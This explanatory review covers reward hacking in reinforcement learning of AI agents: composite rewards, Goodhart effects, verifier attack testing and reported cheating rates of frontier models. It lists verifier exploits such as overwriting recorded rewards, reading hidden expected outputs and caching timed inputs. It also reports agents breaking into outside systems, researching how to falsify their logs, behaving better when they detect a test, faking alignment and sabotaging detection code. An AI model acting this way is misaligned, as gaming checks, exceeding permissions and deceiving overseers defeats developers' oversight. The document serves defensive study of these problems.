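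The task was favourable to audits. It had one obvious shortcut, the labels were always right, and the model could already solve the problem about a third of the time. The researchers also chose responses to audit at random, so any error could be audited. In a separate simulation, they fixed in advance which responses an audit could reach. When this set was small, errors outside it remained common. Errors that an auditor could not detect would persist in a similar way.

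### When a detector adds information

The same reasoning applies to the detectors that trigger penalties, though Moya and colleagues write about monitors, not penalties. A detector that uses only the verifier's verdicts, for example by flagging any sudden rise in the pass rate, can't distinguish a real improvement from a new way of cheating. A detector helps only if a flag changes the odds that an accepted response is correct.

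Suppose a verifier accepts 100 attempts, of which 70 are correct and 30 are errors. A detector that flags a tenth of each group flags 7 correct attempts and 3 errors. Flagged attempts are then correct 70% of the time, the same as unflagged ones, so the penalty adds noise and no information. If a detector instead flags 60% of the errors and 10% of the correct attempts, only 28% of flagged attempts are correct, compared with 84% of unflagged ones. This detector does add information, but the composite reward still can't distinguish the 12 unflagged errors from the 63 unflagged correct attempts.

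The file comparison in Countdown-Code adds a lot of information because it exposes every cheat. Hidden tests add information about the cases they cover. A word count adds some information only while length correlates with padding, and that correlation disappeared in the access-control experiment.

Language-model judges are harder to classify. A judge has knowledge of the task that the verifier lacks, and might know, for example, that British users write the day first in dates. But it may also make the same mistakes as the verifier, and so repeat the verdict it was supposed to check. A judge can also become less informative when a model is trained against it, as happened in Wong and colleagues' experiment. The developer can't measure any of this from the training record. Measuring how often a detector flags errors the verifier accepted requires at least a sample of responses with trustworthy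 labels.

### Four ways a composite reward can drift from its goal

Besides the problem of missing information, optimisation can weaken a connection that used to hold between the reward and the intended goal. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens. The examples of composite rewards below are invented unless they name an experiment.

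Regressional Goodhart occurs because selecting for a high score also selects for noise that raised the score. If agents earn reward for faster programs, with a penalty when a monitor objects, the top-scoring attempts will include too many that had a lucky timing measurement and a flaw the monitor happened to miss. If the score is true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with mean zero and the same spread, attempts that score 2 have an average true quality of 1. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable for any inexact measure, although repeated measurements reduce it.

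With noise of this kind, a higher score still means better work on average, but that can change if very large errors are common enough. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that when errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than true quality, higher scores tend to mean worse work among the top-scoring results. A timing bug that makes a program look a hundred times faster is an error of this size, which is a reason to cap rewards for speed.

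In extremal Goodhart, the score tracks the goal in ordinary cases but not in extreme ones. Suppose an agent earns a point for each test it fixes and loses a little for each line it changes. Among ordinary repairs, a short patch is often a careful one, but the shortest patch that passes may be a single line that handles only the tested inputs. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes the cause of extremal Goodhart as "optimizing too hard", which takes a system outside the range where anyone had checked the relationship between score and goal.

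Causal Goodhart occurs when training raises a measure without affecting what normally makes it high. Programmers who fix bugs tend to run tests, because careful programmers do both. When Li and Shi rewarded an agent for running tests, it ran more of them but still fixed essentially no bugs. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a similar account of answer length, which correlates with quality because informative answers tend to be long. Rewarding length produces longer answers that are no better.

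Adversarial Goodhart involves an agent with aims of its own. Manheim and Garrabrant mention the story that British authorities in India paid a bounty for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it. A software agent could do something similar if it earned a point for every bug it repaired and lost one for every test that failed at the end of the task. It could plant easy bugs early and repair them before the task ends, so the penalty would never apply.

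*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) argued that its results were unlikely to show this last variant, because the models were too weak to actively manipulate a proxy. The cheats in the experiments by Wong and colleagues looked legitimate, but that alone doesn't show an adversarial aim, since training favours cheats that look legitimate even when the agent doesn't know a monitor exists.

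### Limits on how far training can go

Skalse and colleagues conclude that developers who use imperfect rewards must restrict the available policies or control the optimisation. Developers usually do this by keeping the trained policy close to a reference policy, normally the model before reinforcement learning. This chiefly addresses extremal Goodhart, because it keeps the agent near behaviour for which the proxy was fairly accurate.

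*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) makes this idea precise. In its definition, a proxy need only have a positive correlation r with the true reward over the situations and actions that occur under the reference policy. Reward hacking occurs when optimising that proxy produces a lower true reward than the reference policy earned. In a traffic simulation, average speed was a reasonable proxy for short journey times as long as cars drove normally. The policy that maximised average speed had self-driving cars block the motorway's entry ramps, so traffic on the motorway moved freely while the cars behind them never got on.

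Their main theorem says how much of a gain in the proxy reward carries over:

(gain in true reward)/σ_true ≥ (1/r) × [(gain in proxy reward)/σ_proxy − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

The σ's are the standard deviations of the two rewards under the reference policy, and χ² measures how differently the new policy distributes its time compared with the reference policy. It is the ratio of how often the new policy does something to how often the reference policy does it, averaged over what the new policy does, minus 1.

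Suppose r is 0.8. If the agent doubles the time it spends on an activity from 25% to 50%, and otherwise behaves as before, χ² is about 0.33. A proxy gain of more than 0.35 standard deviations then guarantees that the true reward has risen. If the agent instead spends half its time on something the reference policy did only 1% of the time, χ² is about 24, and the proxy gain must exceed 2.95 standard deviations for the same guarantee. If the reference policy never did it, there is no guarantee.

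Developers of language models more often limit how much the probabilities of individual actions change. The two limits are the same for a single reply to a prompt, but they differ when an agent takes many steps. If the chance of a forbidden action rises from 0.01% to 1% per step, almost every individual choice looks the same as before, yet over 100 steps the share of attempts that include such an action rises from 1% to 63%. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that, in general, almost no limit on individual actions can guarantee a gain in true reward.

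They compared the two kinds of limit in several simulations. The table shows the true reward for the best version of each (higher is better).

| Task | Reference policy | No limit | Limit on actions | Limit on time spent | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −10.24 | −2.65 |
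| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |

Each limit prevented the collapse that occurred without one. Limiting how the policy spent its time also achieved most of the possible improvement in traffic and insulin dosing, but only about a fifth of it in the pandemic simulation. These results use the limit strength that gave the highest true reward. A developer without access to the true reward would have to choose the strength another way. The theorem suggests a value, but calculating it requires r, which in turn requires some trustworthy labels for the reference policy's behaviour.

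Moya and colleagues show what the ordinary drift penalty can promise when the verifier makes errors. Suppose training starts at the reference policy and maximises p − βK, where K is the KL divergence, a measure of how far the two policies' responses differ. If p₀ is the acceptance rate at the start, then

K ≤ (1 − p₀)/β and |change in the share of accepted errors| ≤ √(K/2)

Here the share is out of all responses. With p₀ = 0.6 and β = 20, it can change by at most 10 percentage points. With β = 0.2, the bound is 100 points, which rules nothing out. A strong penalty limits the damage, but it restricts legitimate learning just as much, and an agent may have to move far from where it started to learn to solve hard problems.

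The penalty also limits how far the trained policy moves from the reference, but not in which direction. It depends only on the two policies, so it doesn't distinguish changes that replace errors with correct work from changes that do the reverse. If the trained policy has become more honest than the reference, the penalty pulls it back towards the reference's errors. Staying close to the start favoured honesty in Cundy and Gleave's models, which began fairly honest. But if a model already cheats on a tenth of its attempts, holding it exactly at that starting point preserves the cheating.

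## How can a composite reward be tested before it is trusted?

Before training, a developer can use the reward to score attempts whose quality they already know. If a correct repair earns less than full marks, or an untouched repository earns more than zero, the reward is wrong. Other faults appear only once an agent optimises the reward, so testing has to continue during training.

### Known solutions and empty attempts

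The easiest test is to submit a correct solution, which should earn full marks, and then nothing, which should earn none. Published verifiers have failed even this test. *Anchor* (Rana and Ivanov, 2026) cites a finding that an agent that does nothing passes 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, because the verifier accepts empty responses.

Rana and Ivanov blame the practice of writing a task's instruction, starting data, reference solution and verifier separately, because the four can then describe slightly different tasks. Anchor generates all four from one mathematical specification of a business problem, such as meeting customers' orders at the lowest cost. A solver finds a plan and proves that no better one exists. On all 300 tasks built this way, the reference solution earned full marks and an empty attempt earned zero.

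*CUA-GYM* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) automates the same pair of tests for agents that operate a computer through its screen. One AI agent builds the starting state and the finished state of a task. Another writes the reward script without seeing the first agent's code, because an agent that did both jobs tended to check its own construction steps instead of the task. The pipeline accepts a task only if both states build without errors and the script gives 0 to the starting state and 1 to the finished one.

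The script must also avoid a list of forbidden patterns. The pipeline rejects scripts that

- declare a check passed without performing it, or describe it only in a comment;
- return a fixed score for success;
- give credit because a file exists, without reading it;
- run outside programs, whose results are easy to fake.

The pipeline drops any task that still fails after five rounds of revision. A vote among language models then removed about 3,100 of the remaining tasks, and trial runs by a capable agent removed another 1,278, leaving 32,112. So about 12% of the tasks that had passed the earlier tests were removed, some because the reward was faulty and others because the instruction was unclear or the task was too hard or too easy.

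Testing only the two end states leaves everything between them unchecked. In one published example, the agent must write spreadsheet formulas that pad employee numbers to five digits. The reward script checks each formula for certain pieces of text but never calculates the result. The formula =TEXT(A2+1,"00000") contains all of them, so a column of such formulas would earn full marks even though every employee number would be off by one.

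### Attacking the verifier

A developer can look for such gaps by trying to write submissions that pass without doing any of the work. Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026) did this in *Multi-step SWE* for a benchmark of 69 long programming tasks. The table shows some attacks that succeeded against early versions of their verifiers.

| Kind of attack | Result before the fix | Defence |
|---|---|---|
| Overwriting the recorded reward | Passed | The agent's code cannot write to the channel that carries the score |
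| Replacing the program that runs the tests | Passed | The verifier loads its own copy first |
| Reading the expected outputs | 62 of 133 test cases passed | Only the administrator account can read them |
| Hiding a copy of the official program in the submission | Passed | The verifier scans every file, including compressed ones |
| Switching off warnings about outdated code | The check for outdated code passed | The verifier records warnings inside the running program |
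| Storing results and returning them for repeated inputs | 194-fold speed-up, against 38-fold for the reference solution | Inputs change on every timed call |

After each successful attack, Zeng and colleagues added a check and ran it against both the attack and the reference solutions. Testing the reference solutions matters because a check that blocks an attack may also reject legitimate solutions.

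For tasks about speed, the reward is 1 if the output is correct and the speed-up is greater than the reference solution's, and 0 otherwise. Like the milestones in *CUDA Agent*, this limits the reward for a false timing, but a successful attack still earns the full reward.

Fuzzing, or running a program on many unusual inputs, automates part of this search. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) compares a faulty verifier with a stricter one on the same mathematical answers, tool calls and small programs. Typical faults include taking the first number in a response as the final answer and treating printed text as proof that a program works. The comparison needs no training, but it can't find a mistake that both verifiers share.

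When the designer knows the best possible result, a score above it is a warning sign. Rana and Ivanov flag any attempt that appears to satisfy every constraint at a lower cost than the proven minimum. None of their 16,159 trials did so. However, this check would miss a cheat that only matched the minimum, and the agents in those trials had not trained on this reward.

Attacks cover only the cheats someone thinks of, and they test the verifier against the designer's idea of the task. If Anchor's specification omits a business rule, the instruction, the solution and the verifier will be consistent with each other but based on the wrong task.

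### Testing how the terms combine

Scoring known attempts with the complete formula can also show whether it ranks behaviour correctly. Anchor's reward gives 25 points for satisfying constraints, 60 for a plan close to the optimum and 15 for records that link each purchase to the order it serves. An attempt that breaks any explicit constraint keeps only its partial credit for constraints.

Suppose a reward gives equal credit for each of ten constraints. A very cheap plan breaks one of them, and an honest plan satisfies all ten but earns only half the points for cost.

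| Plan | Without the gate | With the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap, breaks one constraint | 22.5 + 60 + 15 = 97.5 | 22.5 |
| Honest, more expensive | 25 + 30 + 15 = 70 | 70 |

The gate corrects the ranking, and the partial credit avoids the loss of signal that comes from cancelling the whole score.

### Does a term affect the result at all?

A reward term can rank invented attempts correctly and still have almost no influence on real ones. The agent then has little to gain by gaming the term, and a developer who sees no gaming may mistake that for robustness. Lee, Kim and Park (2026), in *When Can You Trust an Agent's Own Verifier?*, found this problem in their own system.

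Their agent, a commercial language model, designs machine-learning pipelines. It chooses which features of a dataset to use, what kind of model to fit and which settings to give it, and it states its reasons. A program then tests each reason by negating it. For example, if the agent claims that a feature is important, the program removes the feature, retrains the pipeline's model and measures the loss of accuracy. The average loss over n reasons is an impact score for the explanation:

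impact score = (1/n) × sum of max(0, accuracy − accuracy with that reason negated)

The system searches for the pipeline with the highest value of

R = accuracy + λ × impact score

This is a search, not reinforcement learning. The language model's parameters stay fixed, and each new prompt includes feedback on earlier proposals.

To measure how strongly the impact score steers the search, Lee and colleagues define a pressure ratio:

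ρ = (average of λ × impact score) / (standard deviation of accuracy)

The average impact score and the standard deviation of accuracy are both calculated over the proposals in one run, and λ is the weight the system actually applied to each proposal. If λ is 0.03, the average impact score is 0.04 and the standard deviation of accuracy is 0.05, then ρ is 0.0012/0.05, or 0.024. On average, the impact term adds an amount equal to about 2% of the standard deviation of accuracy.

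The nominal weight in their system was 0.1, and the measured ρ was between 0.007 and 0.089 on six datasets. One cause of these low values was a rule that reduced the weight when a pipeline's accuracy was low. On a credit-scoring dataset, the weight should have been 0.088 after scaling, but it averaged 0.030. The impact score was also small to begin with. Even with the rule switched off and a nominal weight of 0.12, ρ was only 0.04 to 0.28.

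The ratio ρ becomes large when accuracy hardly varies, and a term that is equal for every proposal can make it large without changing any ranking. Lee and colleagues therefore also counted how often the term changed which pipeline a run would select. In the original system, the term changed the selection in 5 of 18 runs, each time between pipelines of equal accuracy. At a weight of 5, it changed the selection in 14 of 18 runs and lowered accuracy by as much as 0.21.

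Group-relative training uses only the differences within a group, so a better measure there would be the spread of the weighted term within a group divided by the spread of the verifier's score.

On a dataset of product descriptions, runs that included the impact score had lower accuracy (0.675 against 0.794) and a lower impact score on held-out data (0.056 against 0.163) than runs without it. Lee and colleagues call this their most direct evidence that such a term can backfire. But ρ was only 0.007 on this dataset, so it is hard to see how the term could have caused so large a change, and each figure is an average of only three runs.

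### Why fewer reasons can earn a higher score

Because the impact score is an average, the agent can raise it by leaving out reasons that have little effect. Suppose it states eight reasons. Negating one lowers accuracy by 0.06, negating another lowers it by 0.02, and negating any of the other six makes no difference.

| Reasons stated | Calculation | Impact score |
|---|---|---|
| All eight | 0.08/8 | 0.010 |
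| One irrelevant reason dropped | 0.08/7 | 0.011 |
| Only the two that matter | 0.08/2 | 0.040 |
| Only the strongest | 0.06/1 | 0.060 |

Every row uses the same pipeline. Because the score is an average over the listed reasons, dropping one irrelevant reason from a list of n multiplies the score by n/(n − 1), and dropping a true but weaker reason can also raise it. Using a sum instead would reverse the incentive, since an extra reason could never lower the score.

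The pressure ratio shows how much this trick can raise R. Dropping one irrelevant reason raises R by ρ/(n − 1) standard deviations of accuracy. On the credit data, the gain was about 0.001 standard deviations in the original system and about 1.2 when the nominal weight was 20. These are upper limits, because the working version of the score tests some reasons together, so dropping one may change nothing.

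Lee and colleagues then raised the weight in steps from 0 to 20, which pushed ρ as high as 63.7. The agent did not shorten its lists. On the credit data it averaged between 10.6 and 12.2 reasons at every weight, and no dataset showed a significant downward trend. A different search method with about twice as many proposals gave the same result.

This is weak evidence that the score resists gaming. When a prompt explained the averaging rule and asked for fewer reasons, the agent shortened its lists by 18% to 35% on four of the six datasets. During the search, however, the feedback included the agent's scores but not the number of reasons, and no run had more than 38 proposals. The agent had little chance to discover the connection between list length and score, and the statistical tests could detect only strong trends.

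Reinforcement learning could find the same exploit more easily, because an agent could gradually come to produce shorter lists over many thousands of attempts without working out why they score well.

### When the agent can query the verifier first

In another experiment, the agent could make up to four queries before submitting each proposal, each testing the effect of dropping a feature. It used nearly all of them. The table compares runs without and with these queries.

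| Dataset | Reasons stated | Tested reasons confirmed | Impact score on held-out data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit scoring | 12.4 → 11.7 | 40% → 50% | 0.034 → 0.016 |
| Breast cancer | 10.5 → 10.3 | 38% → 41% | 0.008 → 0.009 |
| Madelon (synthetic) | 25.6 → 14.8 | 50% → 51% | 0.188 → 0.095 |
| Product descriptions | 17.6 → 12.6 | 54% → 49% | 0.069 → 0.024 |
| Butterfly images | 15.5 → 14.3 | 49% → 50% | 0.093 → 0.090 |
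| Electricity prices | 8.9 → 11.1 | 46% → 49% | 0.040 → 0.041 |

On four datasets, the agent gave fewer reasons and a larger share of them were confirmed, as one would expect if it kept the reasons that had passed and dropped the rest. Only two of these changes, the drop in the number of reasons on Madelon and the rise in the share confirmed on the credit data, were larger than the difference between repeated runs of the same set-up.

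On the credit data, the held-out score halved while the share of confirmed reasons rose, so a developer who tracked only that share would have recorded an improvement. Part of the fall may come from the scoring, because the program caps the measured loss for pipelines with ten or fewer features. The agent chose pipelines that small only when it could query, both on the credit data and in two of three runs on Madelon. The cap did not affect the results on the product descriptions, but those varied widely between runs.

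The same problem arises when a coding agent can run the tests that will grade it. Zeng and colleagues give agents some public tests and grade most tasks on different, hidden ones. In one attempt at a page-layout program, the agent passed every public test but got the size of floating elements wrong. Only 2 public tests covered those elements, compared with 22 hidden ones.

### Tests during training

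Once training begins, the developer can score the same attempts with verifiers that play no part in the reward. Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *No Free Checker*, a survey of about 150 verifiers for robots, propose comparing the first and last saved versions of the policy:

confirmed share = (gain according to held-out verifiers) / (gain according to the training verifier)

A confirmed share of 1 means the whole gain also appears on the held-out verifiers, 0 means none of it does, and a negative value means the policy's score on them fell. For the model that Moya and colleagues trained on the verifier's score alone, the confirmed share is −28.3/29.9, or −0.95, using the true labels in place of held-out verifiers. The ratio is unstable when the gain on the training verifier is small, so Wan and colleagues recommend also reporting both gains.

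An independent benchmark can also test whether a composite reward teaches real skill. When Wang and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter model on their generated tasks, its score on a separate set of desktop tasks rose from 54.5% to 62.1%, so at least some of what it learned was real skill.

Held-out verifiers can share the training verifier's mistakes, as the judges in Wong and colleagues' experiment did. They also become less reliable if a developer keeps adjusting the reward until the trained model passes their checks, because those adjustments optimise the held-out score too. One set of tests should therefore stay unused until the final decision.

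People also need to read and label a random sample of attempts, because labels from outside the training record can separate correct work from errors that the verifier accepts. Most of the sample should be attempts that the verifier accepted and the detector did not flag, since reading only flagged attempts reveals the detector's false positives but not the cheats it missed.

A small sample gives only a rough answer. If 60 randomly chosen attempts contain no cheats, the true rate could still be almost 5% (at 95% confidence). Ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 attempts with no cheats. Wan and colleagues advise labelling attempts from the start and end of training in the same way, to see whether the verifier's error rate has grown. They also note that researchers seldom report how often the human labels are wrong. Having two people label some of the same attempts gives an indication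 of that error rate.

Checking where verifiers disagree is a good way to find extra cases to read. The CUA-Gym pipeline compares scores from a reward script that inspects files and a model that looks at the final screen, and sends the script back for revision when the averages differ too much. These cases help find faults, but they can't replace the random sample for estimating how common cheating is.

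The developer should plot each term of the reward separately, because the total can rise by the same amount whether the agent solves more problems or the detector flags fewer attempts. Held-out tests and hand audits can then show whether a falling flag rate means less cheating.

### An audit plan for a code-repair reward

Suppose an agent repairs bugs in 200 repositories and earns

R = (failing tests repaired − passing tests broken) / (tests failing at the start) − (1 if the detector flags tampering)

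The numbers in this plan are invented.

| Stage | Test | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Submit the accepted repair for every bug | Reward of 1, with no flags |
| Before training | Submit every repository unchanged | Reward of 0 |
| Before training | Submit attacks of every known kind, plus repairs known to be wrong | No attack earns more than 0, and no wrong repair earns full marks |
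| Before training | Collect eight attempts per bug and remove the penalty from the formula | Some rankings change |
| Every 50 steps | Run hidden tests that play no part in the reward | At least half of the gain is confirmed |
| Every 50 steps | Read 60 accepted, unflagged attempts and 20 flagged ones | No more than 6 of the 60 are wrong, and few of the 20 are honest |

If removing the penalty changes no rankings, the untrained agent may not be cheating yet. The developer can then add a known cheat to each group of eight and check that the cheat's reward falls below the group's average. After any change to the verifier or the detector, the developer needs to rerun all the tests that come before training.

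By step 200, the results might look like this:

| Measure | Start | Step 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Composite reward | 0.29 | 0.59 |
| Verifier's score | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| Attempts flagged | 6% | 1% |
| Score on hidden tests | 0.33 | 0.43 |
| Wrong repairs among 60 accepted, unflagged attempts | 2 | 12 |

The agent has probably moved to a shortcut that the detector misses, which would explain why flags fell while audits found six times as many wrong repairs. The composite reward doubled, but only 0.10 of the 0.25 gain in the verifier's score (40%) also appeared on the hidden tests.

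The developer should stop the run and read the 12 wrong repairs. If they pass because the tests are too narrow, the developer should improve the tests rather than increase the penalty. The developer should then add the 12 repairs to the collection of attacks and restart training from a checkpoint saved before the audit results got worse, because the current policy has already learned the shortcut.

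## Do frontier models still cheat, and what else do developers do about it?

Leading models still cheat, though how often depends on the model and the test. The widest comparison is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. It covers finished models, so its figures measure the cheating that remains after whatever penalties, monitors and other training each developer used.

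### Cheating rates in late 2026

Gray Swan gives agents ordinary tasks and measures the share of runs in which they cheat, averaged over 25 scenarios in 11 environments. It runs each variant five times. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) defines cheating as tampering with the scorer, reaching the goal in a way that defeats the goal's purpose, or crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one example, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

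| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The table shows 8 of the 20 models. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic took the first seven places, and open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst, according to the Ukrainian news report *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (InternetUA, 2026). Google's three models in the table range from 8.0% to 62.8%, so one developer's models can differ as much from each other as from a competitor's.

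Harder tasks can produce much more cheating. In *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), 22 models attempted 23 cybersecurity exercises. With no instruction about cheating, they passed 41.5% of the exercises, but 37.1% of those passes involved cheating, such as searching the internet for a published solution. They therefore passed 26.1% without cheating. All but one of the models cheated. Earlier audits that Kouremetis cites found cheating in 0.3% of the logs from one benchmark and in 3.4% of successful attempts in another study.

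Such figures differ partly because researchers define and detect cheating differently. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), counts an attempt as cheating if the model leaves the permitted scope or does something the rules explicitly prohibit. A language model reads the full record of each attempt and labels any cheating. AISI adjusted this monitor several times to reduce false positives and tested it on cheats people had identified. Because the monitor still misses some cheats, AISI treats its rates as lower bounds.

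### Whether a low rate carries over to real work

A model that recognises a test may behave better there than elsewhere. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes an experiment in an environment designed to tempt agents into cheating. When a researcher added one line to the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%.

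That result comes from one environment and a few days' work, and peralice calls it very tentative. The added line might also have prompted the model to behave well, in which case the drop would partly reflect obedience. But the result shows that a low cheating rate on a test the model can recognise as a test can be a poor guide to the rate elsewhere.

On peralice's benchmark, which is still in development, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs and Opus 5.5 in about 30%, although the two models tie on Gray Swan's benchmark. Some of Fable 5.2's cheats were easy to overlook. When peralice first skimmed the flagged runs, the flags looked like grader mistakes. On closer reading, peralice found that the numbers in the model's descriptions of its solutions differed slightly from those in its code, and that the difference mattered. Fable 5.2 also exploited a flawed speed test in an ordinary coding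 benchmark by moving work outside the part the test measured.

Anthropic has measured how often recognising a test affects what its models do. An investigator with tools for reading a model's internal activations reviews each audit transcript, and a judge scores the evidence from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model treated the situation as a test and that this influenced a real choice. For Claude Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts reached that score, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports these figures from the company's system card, the safety document that accompanies a release. Cheema objects that the card gives little indication of whether this awareness made the behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

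GPT-6.2 Astra had the best score on Gray Swan's test, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, warns its users about reward hacking and describes the model as very good at producing what an AI grader will like, which may not be what the user wanted. This is a commentator's judgement, and Mowshowitz gives no measured rate. It could be right even if the 0.8% is accurate, because a model can try to please a grader without tampering or crossing a boundary.

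### Why the low rates can't be credited to penalties

To measure the effect of a penalty, a developer has to train the same model with and without it, as in the small experiments. The models in Gray Swan's table differ in size, data, training tasks, verifiers and much else, so a low rate could come from a well-chosen penalty, tests that are harder to fool, fewer impossible tasks, or training unrelated to coding rewards.

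The same difficulty applies to OpenAI's clearest example of improvement, which followed a serious incident. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking benchmark broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. The agents also researched ways to falsify their own records, on the mistaken assumption that the scorer would check whether they had solved the task as intended.

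OpenAI then built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task will exceed its permissions. According to OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and the later GPT-6 Astra 0%. GPT-5.6 Sol was tested without the safeguards that accompany it in normal use. The announcement attributes GPT-6 Astra to combined advances in pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a penalty. The test also can't show how the model would behave when given a different opportunity to break the rules, because OpenAI designed it around a known failure.

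OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has sections on training in values, on a trap placed in difficult hacking problems, and on "metagaming" during training. OpenAI also relies on measures that don't depend on the reward. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) lists sandboxes that confine models during research, alignment tests and close monitoring when staff use the models, and safeguards that block harmful actions. These can limit the damage even if training has taught the model to cheat. They can also fail. In the July incident, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate.

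Anthropic became less confident after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. In its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, it rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from very low.

### What a model learns from rewarded cheating

A cheat that the detector misses can do more damage than one wrong result, because a model that learns to cheat on code may start to misbehave elsewhere. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), a team led from Anthropic, demonstrated this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They taught a pretrained model several ways to cheat on coding tasks, either by training it further on invented documents or by including the information in the prompt. They then used reinforcement learning to train it on real tasks from Anthropic's own training that they knew were vulnerable to those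 cheats.

The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. At about the same point in training, it also began doing harmful things that the reward had never encouraged. When the researchers asked about its goals, about half its responses contained reasoning about pretending to be aligned. It cooperated with malicious people in test scenarios. When they had it work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

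The experiment made cheating easy to discover, so it doesn't show how often ordinary training would have this result. But Anthropic had used the tasks in practice, and nobody trained the model to lie about its goals or sabotage research. InternetUA reports that an Anthropic study from August 2026 also found that models that learned to cheat in training went on to more serious misbehaviour.

MacDiarmid and colleagues tested several remedies.

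| Remedy | Effect on the wider misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| Penalise cheating, using a dedicated detector or a model of human preferences | Reduced or prevented it |
| Add standard safety training on chat-style prompts | Removed it in conversation, but not in agentic tasks |
| Add safety training on a wider range of situations | Reduced it |
| Permit cheating in the training prompt (inoculation prompting) | Reduced it by 75% to 90%, although the model cheated more than 99% of the time in training |

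A penalty works here by stopping the model from learning to cheat, so it protects only against cheats the detector catches. The researchers worried that the penalty might also teach the model cheats that are harder to detect, as happened in Ward and colleagues' experiments.

Standard safety training can also hide the problem from the developer without removing it, because a model that behaves well in conversation and badly as an agent will pass any evaluation made up of conversations.

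### How inoculation prompting works

Inoculation prompting changes the training prompt rather than the reward. The developer adds a line saying that cheating is acceptable in this setting, then removes it after training.

A cheat still passes the verifier and earns full reward, so training reinforces it as strongly as before, and the model cheats just as much during training. The line changes what else the model learns from cheating. The researchers' explanation is that cheating tends to go with other kinds of bad behaviour in the text from which a model first learns, so a model that earns reward by defying its developer's wishes moves towards a broader pattern of defiance. If the prompt permits the cheat, cheating is consistent with following instructions, and the model is less likely to generalise to deception or sabotage.

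The method needs no detector, so it can cover cheats that nobody has thought of, but it does nothing to teach the task. If every problem can be solved by cheating and the model almost always cheats, honest solutions are too rare for training to reinforce. That would explain why, on Ward and colleagues' arithmetic puzzles, the method matched their own method, GRAFT, only when cheating was impossible on half of the problems.

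Penalties and inoculation prompting can complement each other. A penalty can stop the model from learning the cheats that developers know about, though repairing the test is better, and an inoculation prompt can limit what the model learns from the cheats that get through. MacDiarmid and colleagues recommend inoculation prompting as a backstop. Anthropic has said that it uses the method in training Claude, which is another reason not to attribute Claude's low cheating rates to penalties.

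### Instructions, and cheats that other agents can see

Once a model is in use, the simplest measure is to tell it not to cheat. Kouremetis tried this with two prompts. One told the model to solve the exercise legitimately and not to search for the solution. The other also listed prohibited behaviours and warned that cheating would count as failure. Under the stricter prompt, the overall cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still passed some exercises by cheating. Models searched the web less often and probed the systems that ran the exercises more often, so the written rule shifted cheating from one kind to another, as a penalty can.

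Four models cheated more when instructed not to. That finding is weak, because the study's 1,518 attempts include only one for each combination of model, exercise and prompt. Each model's cheating rate under a given prompt is based on just 23 attempts, so one or two extra cheats could produce an apparent increase.

Agents that work in teams pose a further problem because they can copy one another. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 preregistered experiments with six frontier models and 20,111 agents. The agents shared a record of their teammates' submissions, and Vaid varied what it showed them.

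| What the agent had seen | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| An empty record, with the information that work passing the visible tests is accepted | 33% |
| A teammate's cheat that had been accepted | 94% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had rejected | 34% |
| An accepted cheat earlier, then a new problem with an empty record | 70% |
| An empty record earlier, then a new problem with an empty record | 32% |

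In the experiments that changed only the label on a cheat, most agents copied the cheat even when it was labelled "rejected". In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one.

Nobody trained these agents during the experiments, so they were responding to examples they saw rather than to penalties they had received. The practical lesson for developers is to remove a rejected cheat from the shared record, because leaving it there with a warning gives other agents a working example.

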